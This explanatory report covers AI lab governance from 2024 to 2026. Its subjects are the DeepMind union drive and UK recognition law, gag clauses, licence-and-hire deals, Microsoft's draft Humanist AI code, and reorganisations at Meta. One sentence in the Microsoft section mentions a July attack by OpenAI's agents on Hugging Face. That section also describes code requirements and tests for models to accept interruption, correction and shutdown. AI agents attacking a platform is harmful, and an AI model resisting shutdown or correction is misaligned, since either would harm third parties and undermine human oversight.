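This procedure became easier for unions on 6 April 2026, a month before DeepMind's staff used it. Until then, a union had to persuade the CAC at the start that most of the unit would probably support recognition. It also had to win votes from at least 40 per cent of everyone in the unit. A simple majority of votes cast is now enough, according to a government notice, *New changes due to the Employment Rights Act 2025*. If 500 people voted in a unit of 1,000, the union would have needed 400 votes under the old rule and would need 251 now. The 10 per cent membership test remains, though A&O Shearman's *Lowering the bar* notes that regulations could reduce it to as little as 2 per cent.

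If an employer and a recognised union cannot agree on how to bargain, the CAC can impose a procedure that the courts will enforce, but the employer can still reject every proposal the union makes.

### The request and Google's refusal

In early May 2026 the Communication Workers Union (CWU) and Unite, a general union, wrote to Debbie Weinstein, the head of Google UK, asking Google to recognise them jointly for staff at Google DeepMind's London office. In The National's *Google workers demand union recognition over AI for Israeli military* (2026), a software developer at the lab said that many people who had joined to benefit humanity felt "quite betrayed". At staff meetings, managers had answered questions about military work with what the developer called "non-answers" from the communications team.

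Only CWU members at DeepMind took part in the vote, and 98 per cent of them backed the request for union recognition, according to Nolan (2026) in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*. Several headlines announced more broadly that DeepMind's workers had voted to unionise. No report of the vote gives the number of members, and people who have already joined a union are likely to want it recognised, so the 98 per cent figure is weak evidence of what the rest of the office thought.

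Google declined the request on 20 May but offered to meet the unions through Acas, according to Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026). The CWU welcomed the offer. It also had a legal reason to accept, because a union that turns down an employer's proposal to bring in Acas may lose the right to take its request to the CAC.

The first meeting produced no agreement. According to a WIRED report reposted by TraeAI, John Chadfield, the CWU's national officer for technology, still hoped for an amicable settlement but said staff would otherwise ask the arbitration committee to force recognition. By November, after more meetings, Chadfield was complaining that senior management had left the talks to human resources and labour relations staff, who treated them as "an administrative box-ticking exercise". Google said it had acted in good faith throughout.

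Companies usually send such staff to talks about union recognition, so their presence does not prove bad faith. But the staff could hardly have offered to change a military contract, the subject the campaign most wanted to discuss.

### What recognition could deliver

The law does not require Google to bargain over any of the organisers' four demands, though some would be easier to enforce than others if Google agreed to them.

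| Demand | Does the law oblige Google to bargain over it? | Who could enforce it if Google agreed? |
|---|---|---|
| End the use of Google's AI by the US and Israeli armed forces | No, because it concerns Google's customers | Probably nobody outside Google |
| Restore the 2018 promise on weapons and surveillance | No, because it concerns company policy | Probably nobody, and Google could rewrite it again |
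| Create an independent ethics body | No, because it concerns how Google governs itself | The body's members, as far as their powers reached |
| Let individuals refuse projects on moral grounds | No, unless Google accepts a wider agenda | Each employee, if the right became part of the employment contract |

When DeepMind's founders sold the lab in 2014, they asked for a military ban and an ethics board. In 2026, its employees were asking for much the same things, but had less bargaining power. They also wanted the right to refuse projects, which had not been among the demands in the staff letter of May 2024.

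LBC's *Google agrees to talks with UK DeepMind staff over calls to unionise* reports that the unions' formal request covered only pay, hours and holiday, and that business strategy and corporate governance are understood to be outside collective bargaining. *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) cites employees who say Google now argues that a union could negotiate over holiday pay and hours, but not over which contracts or technologies staff work on. Google is right about the legal minimum, but the 1992 Act also lets an employer and a union agree to bargain over more, so the law does not prevent Google from discussing military work.

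The right to refuse looks like the most useful of the four demands because employees could enforce it themselves. British courts do not normally enforce agreements between unions and employers, but terms about an individual's work can become part of that person's employment contract. An engineer whom Google punished for refusing a project could then sue and would have good reason to, whereas the shareholders who sold DeepMind to Google had no such reason to defend the military ban.

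Deciding what counts as military work is difficult. The organisers told Steinhorn they wanted to be able to withdraw from work on technology that might let governments kill civilians indiscriminately or conduct surveillance. Google sells the same Gemini models to the Pentagon and to ordinary businesses, so an engineer who makes Gemini better at reading satellite images may be helping both a farmer and someone choosing military targets. Few people in London might ever use a right that covered only projects built for an army. Extending it to any work that could help an army would let staff refuse much of what the lab does, and Google would be very unlikely to accept that. Even then, Google could give the work to someone else.

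Staff also considered "research strikes", in which they would withhold work likely to improve products such as Gemini significantly, according to Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech*. They could strike without Google recognising their union, but British law protects the organisers of a strike only if the dispute is mainly about matters such as pay, duties or discipline. Google could ask a court to stop a strike against the Pentagon contract on the ground that it was political. A strike for a contractual right to refuse military projects would be easier to defend.

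Astral Codex Ten's *AI Company Employees Should Unionize* argues, based on American law, that this sort of legal protection matters less in AI than elsewhere. A company may be free to fire staff who strike over safety, but good researchers are so scarce that it would not want to lose dozens of them at once. The argument is strongest for people rivals are eager to hire, and weaker for junior engineers and anyone in London bound by a non-compete clause.

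### The resignations of Andreas Kirsch and Sofia Liguori

Two researchers resigned publicly in October. They objected mainly to Google's military contracts, so their departures are better evidence about that dispute than about the change of leadership in August.

Kirsch openly criticised the Pentagon deal in April and left at the start of October. He told the BBC that Google had too little control over how the Pentagon used its AI. He also considered current models "not robust enough" for classified military work, according to Mint. Știrile ProTV's *Val de demisii la Google din cauza contractelor militare pentru inteligența artificială*, a Romanian account of the BBC's report, adds that he did not think Google's governance was strong enough to develop superintelligence safely.

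Liguori had joined in May 2023 and used AI to route electricity more efficiently. *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026) describes how she began to campaign when she returned from maternity leave in August 2025. She wrote to her team about Project Nimbus, Google's contract with Israel, and asked to discuss it at a team meeting, but a senior manager refused. She then posted news articles in internal channels, and says Google deleted those containing the word "genocide" under a rule against aggressive language.

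In February 2026 she helped to organise a demonstration outside the London office, according to HR NEWS's *The DeepMind Engineer Who Quit Over Gaza*. She also joined the union drive. She stopped working the day after Google announced the Pentagon contract in April, using sick leave and holiday, and formally resigned on 20 October. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) quotes at length from her resignation letter, in which she wrote that she no longer believed the lab's technology would have "a net positive impact on society".

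HR NEWS reports Liguori's view that attention to "rogue" models lets executives avoid responsibility for what they are choosing to do now. She did not resign over the danger that AI might one day escape human control. She now thinks that petitions were too weak and that the staff should have gone on strike.

Her project was unrelated to weapons, and Google could cite it as an example of AI that benefits the public. She came to call it "building the nice face of the devil". Her case suggests that a military contract can damage morale in teams that do no military work, because their projects help the company's reputation.

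The BBC spoke to several people who had left Google DeepMind over military work or were about to, a small part of the lab's staff. Others who shared their objections may have stayed for the pay, for the research or, as Liguori did for more than a year, in the hope of changing the company from inside.

Some may also have been afraid to object. Liguori told the BBC that people at the lab felt watched, according to IBTimes UK. Google's internal channels for reporting misconduct may be of little use to someone who thinks a lawful contract is immoral. An engineer has claimed that Google dismissed them for protesting, which Google disputes. The claim alone does not establish retaliation, but such a dispute could make colleagues more cautious.

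### The lifelong ban on criticism

Liguori and Kirsch also took a legal risk by speaking, because a non-disparagement clause in their contracts barred them from criticising Google for life. Liguori told Breese that she had always been prepared for Google to fire her, but that the prospect of a lawsuit was different.

Kirsch had complained about the clause in a formal disclosure in September, and says nothing changed. On 21 October, the day the BBC published its interview with Liguori, Kirsch posted the clause from an agreement he had signed in 2024 and pointed out that it made no exception for whistleblowing. Other British staff checked their contracts, and some found the same wording. Dozens joined an internal discussion, where some posted a "1984" emoji, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism*, which summarises reporting by The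 Washington Post.

British law already limits gag clauses. Section 43J of the Employment Rights Act 1996 makes any term in a worker's contract void so far as it would prevent a protected disclosure. A disclosure is protected only if the worker reasonably believes that it is in the public interest and tends to show a failure listed in the Act, such as a crime, a breach of a legal duty or a danger to health and safety. The worker must also make the disclosure to a suitable person. The Act protects reports to the employer most readily and sets extra conditions for disclosures to the press.

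If a researcher learned that Google had released a model after tests showed it could help someone make a nerve agent, the researcher could report this to managers whatever the contract said. The law would protect a disclosure to a newspaper only if it was reasonable and met further conditions, for example because the researcher had already raised the danger with Google. If the researcher instead wrote that the Pentagon contract was legal and Google should be ashamed of it, section 43J would probably not apply, because the statement is an opinion about lawful conduct.

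Much of what Kirsch and Liguori said in public was moral criticism of this sort, though Liguori's allegations about Gaza also concerned breaches of international law. One employee doubted that the courts would enforce a lifelong ban, and thought that if they wouldn't, its purpose was to intimidate people. A clause can intimidate people without being tested in court, since few individuals could afford a legal fight with Google.

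On 30 October, nine days after the BBC interview, a Google executive told staff that the company would not enforce the clause against people who criticised it after leaving. On 3 November a spokesperson said that Google had recently changed its terms for new hires.

| Group | Criticism while employed | Criticism after leaving |
|---|---|---|
| New hires | Contract forbids it | Contract allows it |
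| Current staff on older contracts | Contract forbids it | Contract forbids it, but Google says it will not enforce the ban |
| Former staff | Does not apply | Contract forbids it, but Google says it will not enforce the ban |

Current staff want Google to remove the clause from their contracts, according to NDTV's *Google AI Staff Want Freedom To Warn Public About Risks*. Without a written change, they are relying on an executive's assurance. A court would probably hold Google to that assurance if someone had left and spoken out because of it, but a later executive could withdraw it for the future. Steinhorn reported on 1 December that Google was looking into amending the existing contracts. Even with that change, staff would have duties of confidentiality, so they could say that they thought Google's safety tests were poor but could not freely publish the results.

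Google responded much faster to the publicity about the clause than to Kirsch's private complaint, though it may have changed the terms for new hires before the BBC interview. It could also stop threatening former employees without losing a customer or antagonising the US government, whereas leaving the Pentagon contract would have risked both.

Liguori concluded from her own research that no other frontier lab has such a restrictive clause. OpenAI had imposed lifelong gag clauses on many departing employees until criticism led it to abandon them in 2024. OpenAI was not part of a larger technology firm, so gag clauses are not limited to acquired labs.

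Clauses like these also make morale harder to judge from outside, because someone who left Google DeepMind without complaint before October 2026 may have been content or worried about a lawsuit.

### The application of 12 November

On 12 November the CWU and Unite applied to the CAC. Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Ask UK Arbitration Body to Trigger Union Ballot* (2026), which summarises a WIRED report, says recognition would cover roughly 1,000 staff in product-focused roles. Steinhorn puts the number at 1,200 and describes this as the size of the London office. The smaller figure probably leaves out people in other roles, though both are round numbers and the office may have grown since May, when the campaign spoke of "at least 1,000". WIRED had seen the application, so its figure is the better guide to how many staff the unions want to represent. The CAC can still change the bargaining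 unit if Google objects.

The difference has little effect on how many members the unions need. For the CAC to accept their application, they need at least 100 members if there are 1,000 staff, or 120 if there are 1,200. Acceptance would be the first independent confirmation that membership has reached at least that minimum.

Some employees oppose the union. In its response to the application, Google said it had listened to "both those seeking to unionize and those opposed". It did not say how many were opposed or why. The opponents have not campaigned in public as the organisers have. Some may support military work. Others may dislike the contracts but doubt that a union could change them, or see little need for a union in a well-paid job that comes with shares.

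Another union is recruiting at Google. *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters* (Stan, 2026) reports that on 2 November the company agreed to let Prospect, which represents many engineers and scientists, meet staff in its British offices. The agreement covers more than 7,000 workers and came three days after a law giving unions a right of access to workplaces took effect. Prospect wants a say over pay, flexible working and how Google introduces AI. If Google recognised Prospect for the London lab before the CAC accepted the other unions' application, that recognition could block the application, but there is no sign that Google plans to do so.

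By early December the organisers expected a ballot soon, but no date had become public. They hoped more than half of the office would vote. They told Steinhorn that Google had at first argued that unions were undemocratic, but had become more cautious after Liguori's disclosures. Steinhorn's article is sympathetic to the campaign and the employees it quotes are supporters, so their view of Google's attitude may be optimistic.

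A ballot would at least include people who have never signed a petition or spoken to a reporter, but it would measure support for a union rather than morale. A contented engineer might vote for a union to get better holiday terms, while an angry one might oppose it or have already left.

The union's supporters say they have leverage mainly because Google could not easily replace them. Steinhorn reports that the lab worries about losing researchers and has not laid anyone off in years. Liguori adds that systems such as Gemini need people to maintain them constantly, though she does not think a strike is close. Google's increasing reliance on California weakens this argument. Recognition would not cover staff in Mountain View, where Kavukcuoglu now runs the lab, and Alphabet does not recognise the union that some of its American employees have formed.

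## Labs whose staff were hired without a purchase, 2024–2026

In a licence-and-hire deal, a large firm licenses a lab's technology and hires most of its staff without buying the lab. Microsoft, Amazon and Google each made one between March and August 2024. In 2025 Meta used a variant, buying a large minority stake in Scale AI and hiring its chief executive. DeepMind, by contrast, still existed as a lab inside Google, with its own name and offices, so its staff could campaign over old promises.

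### How the deals work

Microsoft's deal with Inflection is the best documented, because the CMA published a description of its parts, though without the sums.

| Part of the deal | What it did | Effect on Inflection's own commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Job offers | Moved nearly all the staff to Microsoft | Staff now worked under Microsoft's contracts and policies |
| Non-exclusive licence | Let Microsoft use Inflection's technology as it stood on the day of the agreement | Could have included limits on use, but most of its terms are secret |
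| Waiver | Inflection and its shareholders gave up any claims over the hiring | Removed one reason to take Microsoft to court |
| Larger line of credit | Gave Inflection more to borrow from Microsoft, with fewer restrictions | Made Inflection more dependent on Microsoft |
| Transition services | Had some former staff help Inflection's new staff for a time | None |

Microsoft stressed that the staff had moved as individuals. Each had chosen to resign and accept an offer, the deal did not depend on how many accepted, and some stayed or went elsewhere. The charter and public pledges therefore stayed with Inflection.

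Under British regulations known as TUPE, employees keep their pay and conditions when the business they work for changes hands. Microsoft argued that its hiring was not equivalent to such a transfer. Even if it had been, TUPE protects what an employer owes its workers, which does not usually include a pledge to the public about AI safety.

A start-up could try to protect a safety commitment through its technology licence, but in Inflection's case this would not have restrained Microsoft for long. Inflection could have licensed its models on condition that nobody used them for surveillance. However, the CMA observed that AI technology quickly becomes obsolete unless a skilled team keeps developing it, and Inflection's team was moving to Microsoft, where its next models could have fallen outside the condition. As Inflection's chief executive, Suleyman was well placed to demand such a term,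 but he was about to become an executive at the company it would restrict.

A Microsoft spokesperson said the company had paid the fee, reportedly $650 million in all, to compensate Inflection's investors and to prevent lawsuits over trade secrets, according to Fortune (2024). Microsoft also told the CMA that it had no interest in a second chatbot, its users or its trademark. The fee was therefore not mainly a payment for technology. The investors still owned Inflection and could have insisted that it keep its mission, but they had little reason to obstruct the deal because they had been offered their money back.

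### Inflection and Microsoft

Microsoft argued that it had acquired only "bare assets", meaning workers and a licence that any firm might obtain, and that Inflection still controlled its own products. The CMA concluded that Microsoft could not have got the same benefit by hiring people and buying technology separately on the open market, because the team arrived with established projects and ways of working, and carried on Inflection's consumer work inside Microsoft.

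To treat the deal as a merger, the CMA also had to show that the two businesses were large enough together. It counted OpenAI's chatbots as Microsoft's, which took the two businesses' combined share of UK chatbot visits above the 25 per cent threshold. A smaller firm might therefore hire a whole lab without coming under the CMA's powers.

The CMA reasoned that, for the purposes of competition law, part of Inflection's business had moved to Microsoft and continued there. It therefore seems odd that no rule transferred the commitments attached to that business as well.

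Inflection appointed a new chief executive, Sean White, on the day Microsoft announced the hiring, and a new management team in May. It turned to selling AI models to businesses. Its chatbot, Pi, had been meant as a companion and confidante. In August 2024 Inflection said it would limit how many messages free users could send, to reduce the strain on its processors, and would let them export their data.

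Inflection was a public benefit corporation, and its directors still had a duty to a public purpose after most of its staff left for Microsoft. Microsoft is an ordinary corporation, and hiring the staff did not give its directors the same duty.

The safety pledges fared better, largely because Inflection and Microsoft happened to have both accepted the White House commitments of July 2023, so the staff moved from one signatory to another. Both companies also signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul in May 2024. By then Inflection had lost nearly everyone who had built its models, so its promise to test advanced systems mattered much less than Microsoft's.

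Suleyman became chief executive of Microsoft AI, which ran the consumer version of the company's assistant, Copilot. He reported to Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive. At first, Microsoft's agreement with OpenAI barred the company from developing AGI on its own and limited the computing power it could use to train a model. Fortune (2025) reports that Suleyman called this "a big limitation" for a company of Microsoft's size. The restrictions had ended by November 2025, when he set up a team to build what he calls "humanist superintelligence".

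In March 2026 Nadella moved responsibility for Copilot from Suleyman to Jacob Andreou, a former Snap executive, and Suleyman concentrated on models. Suleyman had said he wanted to do this work, and he welcomed the change, saying that most of the future value would lie in the models. Copilot's low usage may also have been a reason for the move. According to The Indian Express' *Microsoft shakes up Copilot teams, Mustafa Suleyman ‘freed up’ for superintelligence push*, the Copilot app had about 6 million daily users in February, against 82 million for Gemini and 440 million for ChatGPT. Nadella now considered work on models much more important than before. The Decoder's *Microsoft restructures AI division to chase superintelligence* notes that he had earlier expected AI models to become a commodity.

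### Character.AI and Google

Noam Shazeer joined Google in 2000 and co-wrote the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer. He left in 2021 after Google decided not to release a chatbot he had developed, according to Hindustan Times' *Google spent $2.7 billion to rehire AI legend Noam Shazeer*. He then co-founded Character.AI, whose users talk to chatbots that play fictional characters.

In August 2024 Google licensed Character.AI's technology and hired Shazeer, his co-founder Daniel De Freitas and part of their research team. The rest of the staff stayed with the start-up. Most reports put the cost at $2.7 billion. Hindustan Times' *Star Google researcher joins OpenAI in coup for ChatGPT creator* instead says the deal valued Character.AI at $2.5 billion.

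Google wanted Shazeer more than it wanted a chatbot company. It made him a co-lead of Gemini, alongside Jeff Dean and Oriol Vinyals, and Reuters' *Google Gemini co-lead Noam Shazeer to join IPO-bound OpenAI* reports that he was credited with helping Gemini narrow ChatGPT's lead. That suggests Google got substantial value for its money, but it kept him for less than two years. In June 2026 he announced that he was joining OpenAI to lead research on model design.

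Shazeer called the decision to leave Google difficult and did not criticise the company. Former employees have said that its researchers must navigate internal politics to get computing power, but there is no public evidence that this was why he left. OpenAI was preparing to list its shares, which may have made its offer more attractive.

The deal left Character.AI responsible for a product whose designers now worked elsewhere. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, Shazeer, De Freitas and Google in federal court in Florida. Her 14-year-old son had killed himself that February after months of conversations with one of Character.AI's chatbots. Google replied that it and Character.AI were separate companies and that it had never designed or managed the start-up's technology.

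If Google had bought Character.AI, any damages would have come out of a business it owned. Google had instead licensed the start-up's technology, so Garcia had to show that Google itself had contributed to the harm. She argued that Google had supplied part of the technology and knowingly helped the start-up. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway allowed most of the case to proceed, including claims against Google. The companies and the founders agreed in January 2026 to settle with Garcia and several other families, so no court decided whether Google was liable.

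In November 2025, Character.AI stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters. By then, Shazeer and De Freitas had worked at Google for more than a year. They could still be sued over the chatbot, but only Character.AI now had the authority to make it safer.

Google had at least once held back a chatbot that Shazeer built, and he released chatbots through a start-up instead. Google then licensed the start-up's technology and put him in charge of more important models. A firm can therefore be cautious about its own releases and still benefit from a less cautious company's work. Google did not necessarily plan this, since Shazeer was outside its control for three years and several other firms could have hired him.

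### Adept and Amazon

Adept was a San Francisco start-up that built agents, which are programs that carry out office tasks by operating other software. In June 2024 Amazon hired its chief executive, David Luan, four other co-founders and much of the staff. Amazon also took a non-exclusive licence to Adept's agent technology, models and some of its datasets. Adept said that developing both general AI and a product would have required a great deal of attention to fundraising.

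Adept's investors had put $414 million into the company, which was last valued at $1 billion, and roughly recovered their money without a profit. Adept itself received about $25 million, according to people briefed on the deal who are cited in *Investors in Adept AI will be paid back* (Albergotti, 2024). Amazon's money repaid the investors indirectly, through an arrangement Luan oversaw because the founders did not want their backers to lose out. Albergotti suggests that people who may want to start another company have good reason to stay on friendly terms with investors.

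GeekWire reported that Amazon put the number of staff who stayed at Adept at around 20, when LinkedIn listed about 100 employees. Albergotti reported that about a third stayed. Both figures would be right if Adept had employed about 60 people, which is possible because LinkedIn profiles are often out of date. Zach Brock, the head of engineering, became chief executive of the company, which now only made agents for businesses. Its $25 million could have paid 20 staff for some time, but not for the large models that Adept had set out to build.

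Amazon did not promise independence in its memo announcing the deal. Luan would report to Rohit Prasad, who ran Amazon's AGI group, and would also take over an existing Amazon team. A few of Adept's product designers went to the devices division instead. In December 2024, Amazon made Luan head of a new AGI Lab in San Francisco, built around the Adept hires. In March 2025, the lab released Nova Act, a model and set of tools for agents that use web browsers.

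Prasad left at the end of 2025, and Peter DeSantis took over an organisation that also made chips and worked on quantum computing. If Prasad had given the team any informal assurances, it was now up to DeSantis whether to honour them. Luan left in February 2026. He wrote that Amazon had offered him chances to take on more, but that with AGI "so close" he wanted to spend all his time teaching AI systems new capabilities. He did not criticise Amazon, though he may have been politely saying that managing a large team had become a distraction.

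In July 2026 Amazon closed the lab's San Francisco site and cut jobs across its AGI group. The lab had about 80 people at its peak, and more than a dozen of the Adept hires had already left, GeekWire reported. Amazon said it was helping affected staff look for other jobs in the company and would keep offering Nova Act. It said the cuts would help it move faster on the projects that mattered most to customers, according to Rai's *Amazon cuts jobs in AGI unit*. Amazon had also cut about 16,000 jobs across the company in January, so the lab was not unusual in losing staff.

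### How long the hired leaders stayed

| Leader | Move | Time at the new employer |
|---|---|---|
| Mustafa Suleyman | Inflection to Microsoft, March 2024 | Still there in September 2026, after two and a half years |
| Noam Shazeer | Character.AI to Google, August 2024 | About 22 months |
| David Luan | Adept to Amazon, June 2024 | About 20 months |
| Augustus Odena and Maxwell Nye | Adept to Amazon, June 2024 | About a year each |
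| Erich Elsen | Adept to Amazon, June 2024 | Four months |
| Kelsey Szot | Adept to Amazon, June 2024 | Still there in February 2026, after about 20 months |
| Pieter Abbeel | Covariant, a robotics start-up, to Amazon, 2024 | Still there in July 2026, in charge of frontier model research |

The dates for Adept's founders come mostly from GeekWire's review of LinkedIn profiles. The departures do not prove that morale was poor. Elsen left before Amazon had formally set up the AGI Lab, and Odena and Nye went to Meta while it was recruiting heavily. Founders often leave after ordinary acquisitions too.

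Hassabis, by contrast, ran DeepMind for more than twelve years after Google bought it. He had negotiated for his own lab in his own city, and would have given up much more by leaving than the leaders in the 2024 deals, who had jobs at a large company and offers of similar jobs from rivals. Their investors had already got their money back, so the founders no longer had to worry about letting them down.

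These short stays also weaken any informal influence a hired leader has over safety. A new executive may persuade an employer to adopt a more careful policy, but if the executive leaves after twenty months, someone else decides whether to keep it.

### Microsoft's draft code

Suleyman may have strengthened Microsoft's safety commitments. On 14 September 2026, Microsoft AI published a draft *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* for its in-house MAI models. Suleyman called it a constitution of sorts for future models, according to Reuters' *Microsoft drafts AI code to keep all future systems under human control*.

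The code puts its own rules first, then the policies of the operator (the business that builds a service on the model), then the user's wishes. Operators and users can customise a model, but neither can remove its "Absolute Constraints" or its requirements for human control. Help Net Security's *Microsoft sets security and safety rules for its AI models* (2026) lists the main restrictions, including those on help with biological and nuclear weapons, offensive hacking, large-scale manipulation and the mass surveillance of civilians. A model must also let people interrupt it, correct it or shut it down, and must stay within its permitted task. If it can finish a task only by breaking a rule, it must fail the task.

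Google accepted a filter-adjustment clause from the Pentagon. A Microsoft contract with the same clause would conflict with the code if it let a military customer use an MAI model for mass surveillance.

The code does not yet apply to any model. Microsoft asked for comments over six weeks and planned to publish a revised version by the end of the year, to guide development from 2027. The code covers only MAI models, and Copilot relies heavily on models from OpenAI and Anthropic, so a customer might use Copilot every day without using a model trained on the code.

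Training a model on the code would not guarantee that the model follows it. Microsoft calls the code a "north star" and accepts that models may behave differently in unfamiliar situations, according to NDTV Profit's *Microsoft Publishes 'Humanist AI' Code Of Conduct As Superintelligence Looms*. It has therefore begun to design tests for 15 basic behaviours. In one test, according to InfoCom's *Η Microsoft δημοσιεύει κώδικα για ανθρώπινη εποπτεία στα μοντέλα AI* (2026), a model has to stop a file transfer partway without undoing the completed part on its own initiative. These tests could reveal a lot, but Microsoft writes both the rules and the tests and can change either.

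Suleyman clearly influenced the content. The phrase "humanist superintelligence" is his, and the code's position that AI is not conscious and should have no rights follows views he had already argued in public. He told Reuters the document had taken five or six months, so the work began at about the time he gave up Copilot. In December 2025 he had also said he would not keep developing a system with "the potential to run away from us", according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Pledges to Create ‘Human Aligned’ Super Intelligence* (2025). The draft makes a related commitment that Microsoft will accept less capable or less autonomous models if necessary to keep people in control.

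Microsoft might have promised as much without Suleyman. The company already had a Responsible AI Standard, and Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) covers capabilities that could threaten national security or public safety on a large scale. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had called for slower development just before the code came out, and Suleyman cited a July attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Businesses also want AI systems that stop when told to, so Microsoft had a commercial reason to promise them.

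Microsoft gave up little by making the promise, because its own models were not among the strongest in September 2026. DeepMind had likewise given up little with its 2018 pledge against autonomous weapons. Microsoft will give up more by following the code if its models catch up and a large customer wants one that will break rules to complete a task. Suleyman, whose promises about patient data at DeepMind did not last through a reorganisation, would then need Nadella's support to keep the code.

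## New leadership over research labs at Meta and xAI, 2025–2026

DeepMind's founders set conditions before they sold the company, but no lab at Meta or xAI had that chance. Meta had started its own research lab, FAIR (Fundamental AI Research), in 2013, and in 2025 it put the lab under an executive who had arrived through a deal with another company. SpaceX bought xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, in February 2026. Elon Musk controlled both companies, so xAI's staff had no owner who might bargain with the buyer on their behalf.

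### Scale AI and Meta Superintelligence Labs

Meta's language model Llama 4 disappointed users in April 2025. Two months later Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49 per cent of Scale AI, whose contractors label the data that companies use to train models. It also hired Scale's 28-year-old chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs. Fortune (2025) noted that this deal, like licence-and-hire deals, would be harder for competition authorities to block than a full acquisition.

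Scale continued operating without Wang, but OpenAI and Google reduced their business with the company, which laid off about 200 employees that July. No published account of the deal mentions a promise to Scale's staff about their independence.

Mark Zuckerberg wanted Wang for his contacts and drive, according to the Financial Times' *Inside Alexandr Wang’s bid to revive Meta’s AI edge*. Wang had never run a research lab. Witman (2026) reports in *A 44-minute call and a memo* that Meta's finance chief warned that failure would be "very, very bad in financial terms".

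In August 2025 Meta split the new division into four groups, one each for frontier models, long-term research, products and infrastructure. FAIR became the long-term research group. The frontier group, TBD Lab, had about 100 researchers on multimillion-dollar salaries. They worked in a part of Meta's headquarters that other employees could not enter without a special badge, and Zuckerberg had an office there.

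That October Meta cut about 600 jobs in the division but spared TBD Lab. Wang told staff that a smaller team would need fewer conversations to reach a decision. But FAIR was losing people while TBD Lab was still hiring, so FAIR's researchers could see that Meta valued TBD Lab more.

Meta reorganised again in March 2026, when it set up an applied AI unit under Maher Saba, a vice-president from the division that makes its smart glasses. NDTV's *New AI Venture Doesn't Scale Back Alexandr Wang's Role* cites reports that some of Wang's researchers now answered to other executives. Wang had reportedly clashed with Chris Cox and Andrew Bosworth, two of Zuckerberg's longest-serving deputies. He wanted to concentrate on catching up with Google's and OpenAI's models, while they wanted products that drew on data from Facebook and Instagram. Wang also reportedly complained about Zuckerberg's "tight grip"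 on the work.

Sources at Meta told NDTV that the new unit did not reduce Wang's role. The Financial Times described him in June as having unusual autonomy, in contrast to the complaints of tight control. Both accounts could be right if Wang ran TBD Lab largely as he liked but had less say over the rest of Meta's AI work. He was still chief AI officer in October.

### Morale at Meta

TBD Lab's first model, Muse Spark, came out in April 2026. Wang's suggestion that his team had developed it "from scratch" annoyed some people who had worked on Llama, because the model used code and data associated with Llama 4. Meta defended Wang's record to the Financial Times, saying he had helped build one of the strongest research teams in the industry in under a year.

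High pay did not keep everyone at Meta. Ruoming Pang, a former Apple executive, left for OpenAI after seven months. Albergotti (2026) reports in *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta* that Tulloch, one of the best-paid employees in the industry, delayed leaving until Meta launched its new models and assistant in September. His reasons are unclear.

Discontent seems to have been greater in the applied AI unit, which had about 6,500 engineers and product managers. People Matters' *What’s happening inside Meta’s AI division?*, a summary of a WIRED report from June, describes staff whom Meta had moved from ordinary software development to writing coding problems and tests for its models. Three of them said many staff were unhappy with the work and with losing control over their careers. In May Meta had also cut about 8,000 jobs, a tenth of the company. Cox called the period "brutal" at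 a staff meeting. Meta did not comment publicly on the employees' allegations.

More than 1,600 Meta employees signed a petition against software that recorded their clicks and keystrokes to train AI. Meta then let staff pause the recording for up to 30 minutes and ask for exemptions. If the 8,000 people laid off were a tenth of the workforce, about 2 per cent of the remaining staff signed, but the petition is better evidence than three interviews. The staff were objecting to layoffs, surveillance and dull work, and Meta had not promised them anything different.

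### Yann LeCun and the freedom to publish

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, agreed to start FAIR in 2013 on three conditions, according to Heikkilä's Financial Times interview, *Computer scientist Yann LeCun*: he would keep his post at New York University, he would not move to California, and the lab would make its research results public. Zuckerberg accepted all three.

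The second condition resembles the one Hassabis set about London, and LeCun was still living in New Jersey when he left Meta twelve years later. The promise to publish was harder to keep once Meta's rivals could profit from its papers. In October 2025 The Information reported that Meta had begun requiring an additional review of FAIR's papers before publication, and that LeCun had talked of resigning as chief scientist partly because of it. FAIR continued to publish, but under the reported requirement it had to ask permission for each paper instead of relying on a general agreement that its results would be public.

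LeCun's departure became public in November 2025. In the interview he gave several reasons for leaving, some scientific and some about authority, but did not cite the publication rules as a reason.

LeCun's scientific objection is that large language models are a "dead end" on the way to superintelligence, because a system trained mainly on text does not learn how the physical world works. He favours world models, which learn from video and spatial data. He said this research had potential uses in jet engines and heavy industry that did not interest Meta. According to LeCun, Zuckerberg liked the research, but the people hired for the superintelligence project were "completely LLM-pilled".

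The dispute over authority began with the 2025 deal, after which LeCun reported to Wang instead of Cox, the chief product officer (Fortune, 2025). LeCun described Wang as "young" and "inexperienced" in research, though quick to learn, and denied that Wang gave him orders. But staying had become politically difficult. LeCun thought many people at Meta, perhaps including Wang, would have preferred him to stop saying publicly that language models would not lead to superintelligence.

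LeCun's scientific disagreement with Meta explains what he did next better than the timing of his departure. He had doubted language models for years while working there, and The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* adds that he had had little involvement in Meta's own models since the first Llama. In 2025, his place in the company changed, as did how welcome his opinions were there. Investors had also become eager to fund new research labs, which made leaving easier. When LeCun gave his account, he was raising money for a company built on the view that Meta was wrong, so he had a reason to stress the science.

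### Meta's open models and its safety framework

Publishing a paper shows other researchers how a method works, while releasing a model's weights, the numbers set during training, lets anyone run and alter the model. FAIR's founding promise covered research results, and Meta's release of Llama weights was a policy that Zuckerberg could change. LeCun had pushed for the open release of Llama 2 in 2023.

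Meta withheld Muse Spark's weights in April 2026, and several people told the Financial Times that Wang had argued for more emphasis on proprietary models. In August, Meta released the weights of Muse Glimmer, a small model that can run on a laptop. According to Mint's *Meta open sources Muse Glimmer AI model*, Zuckerberg wrote that a small number of companies should not control superintelligence. On 15 October, Meta released the weights of a much larger model, Muse Spark Open, under a licence with limited commercial terms.

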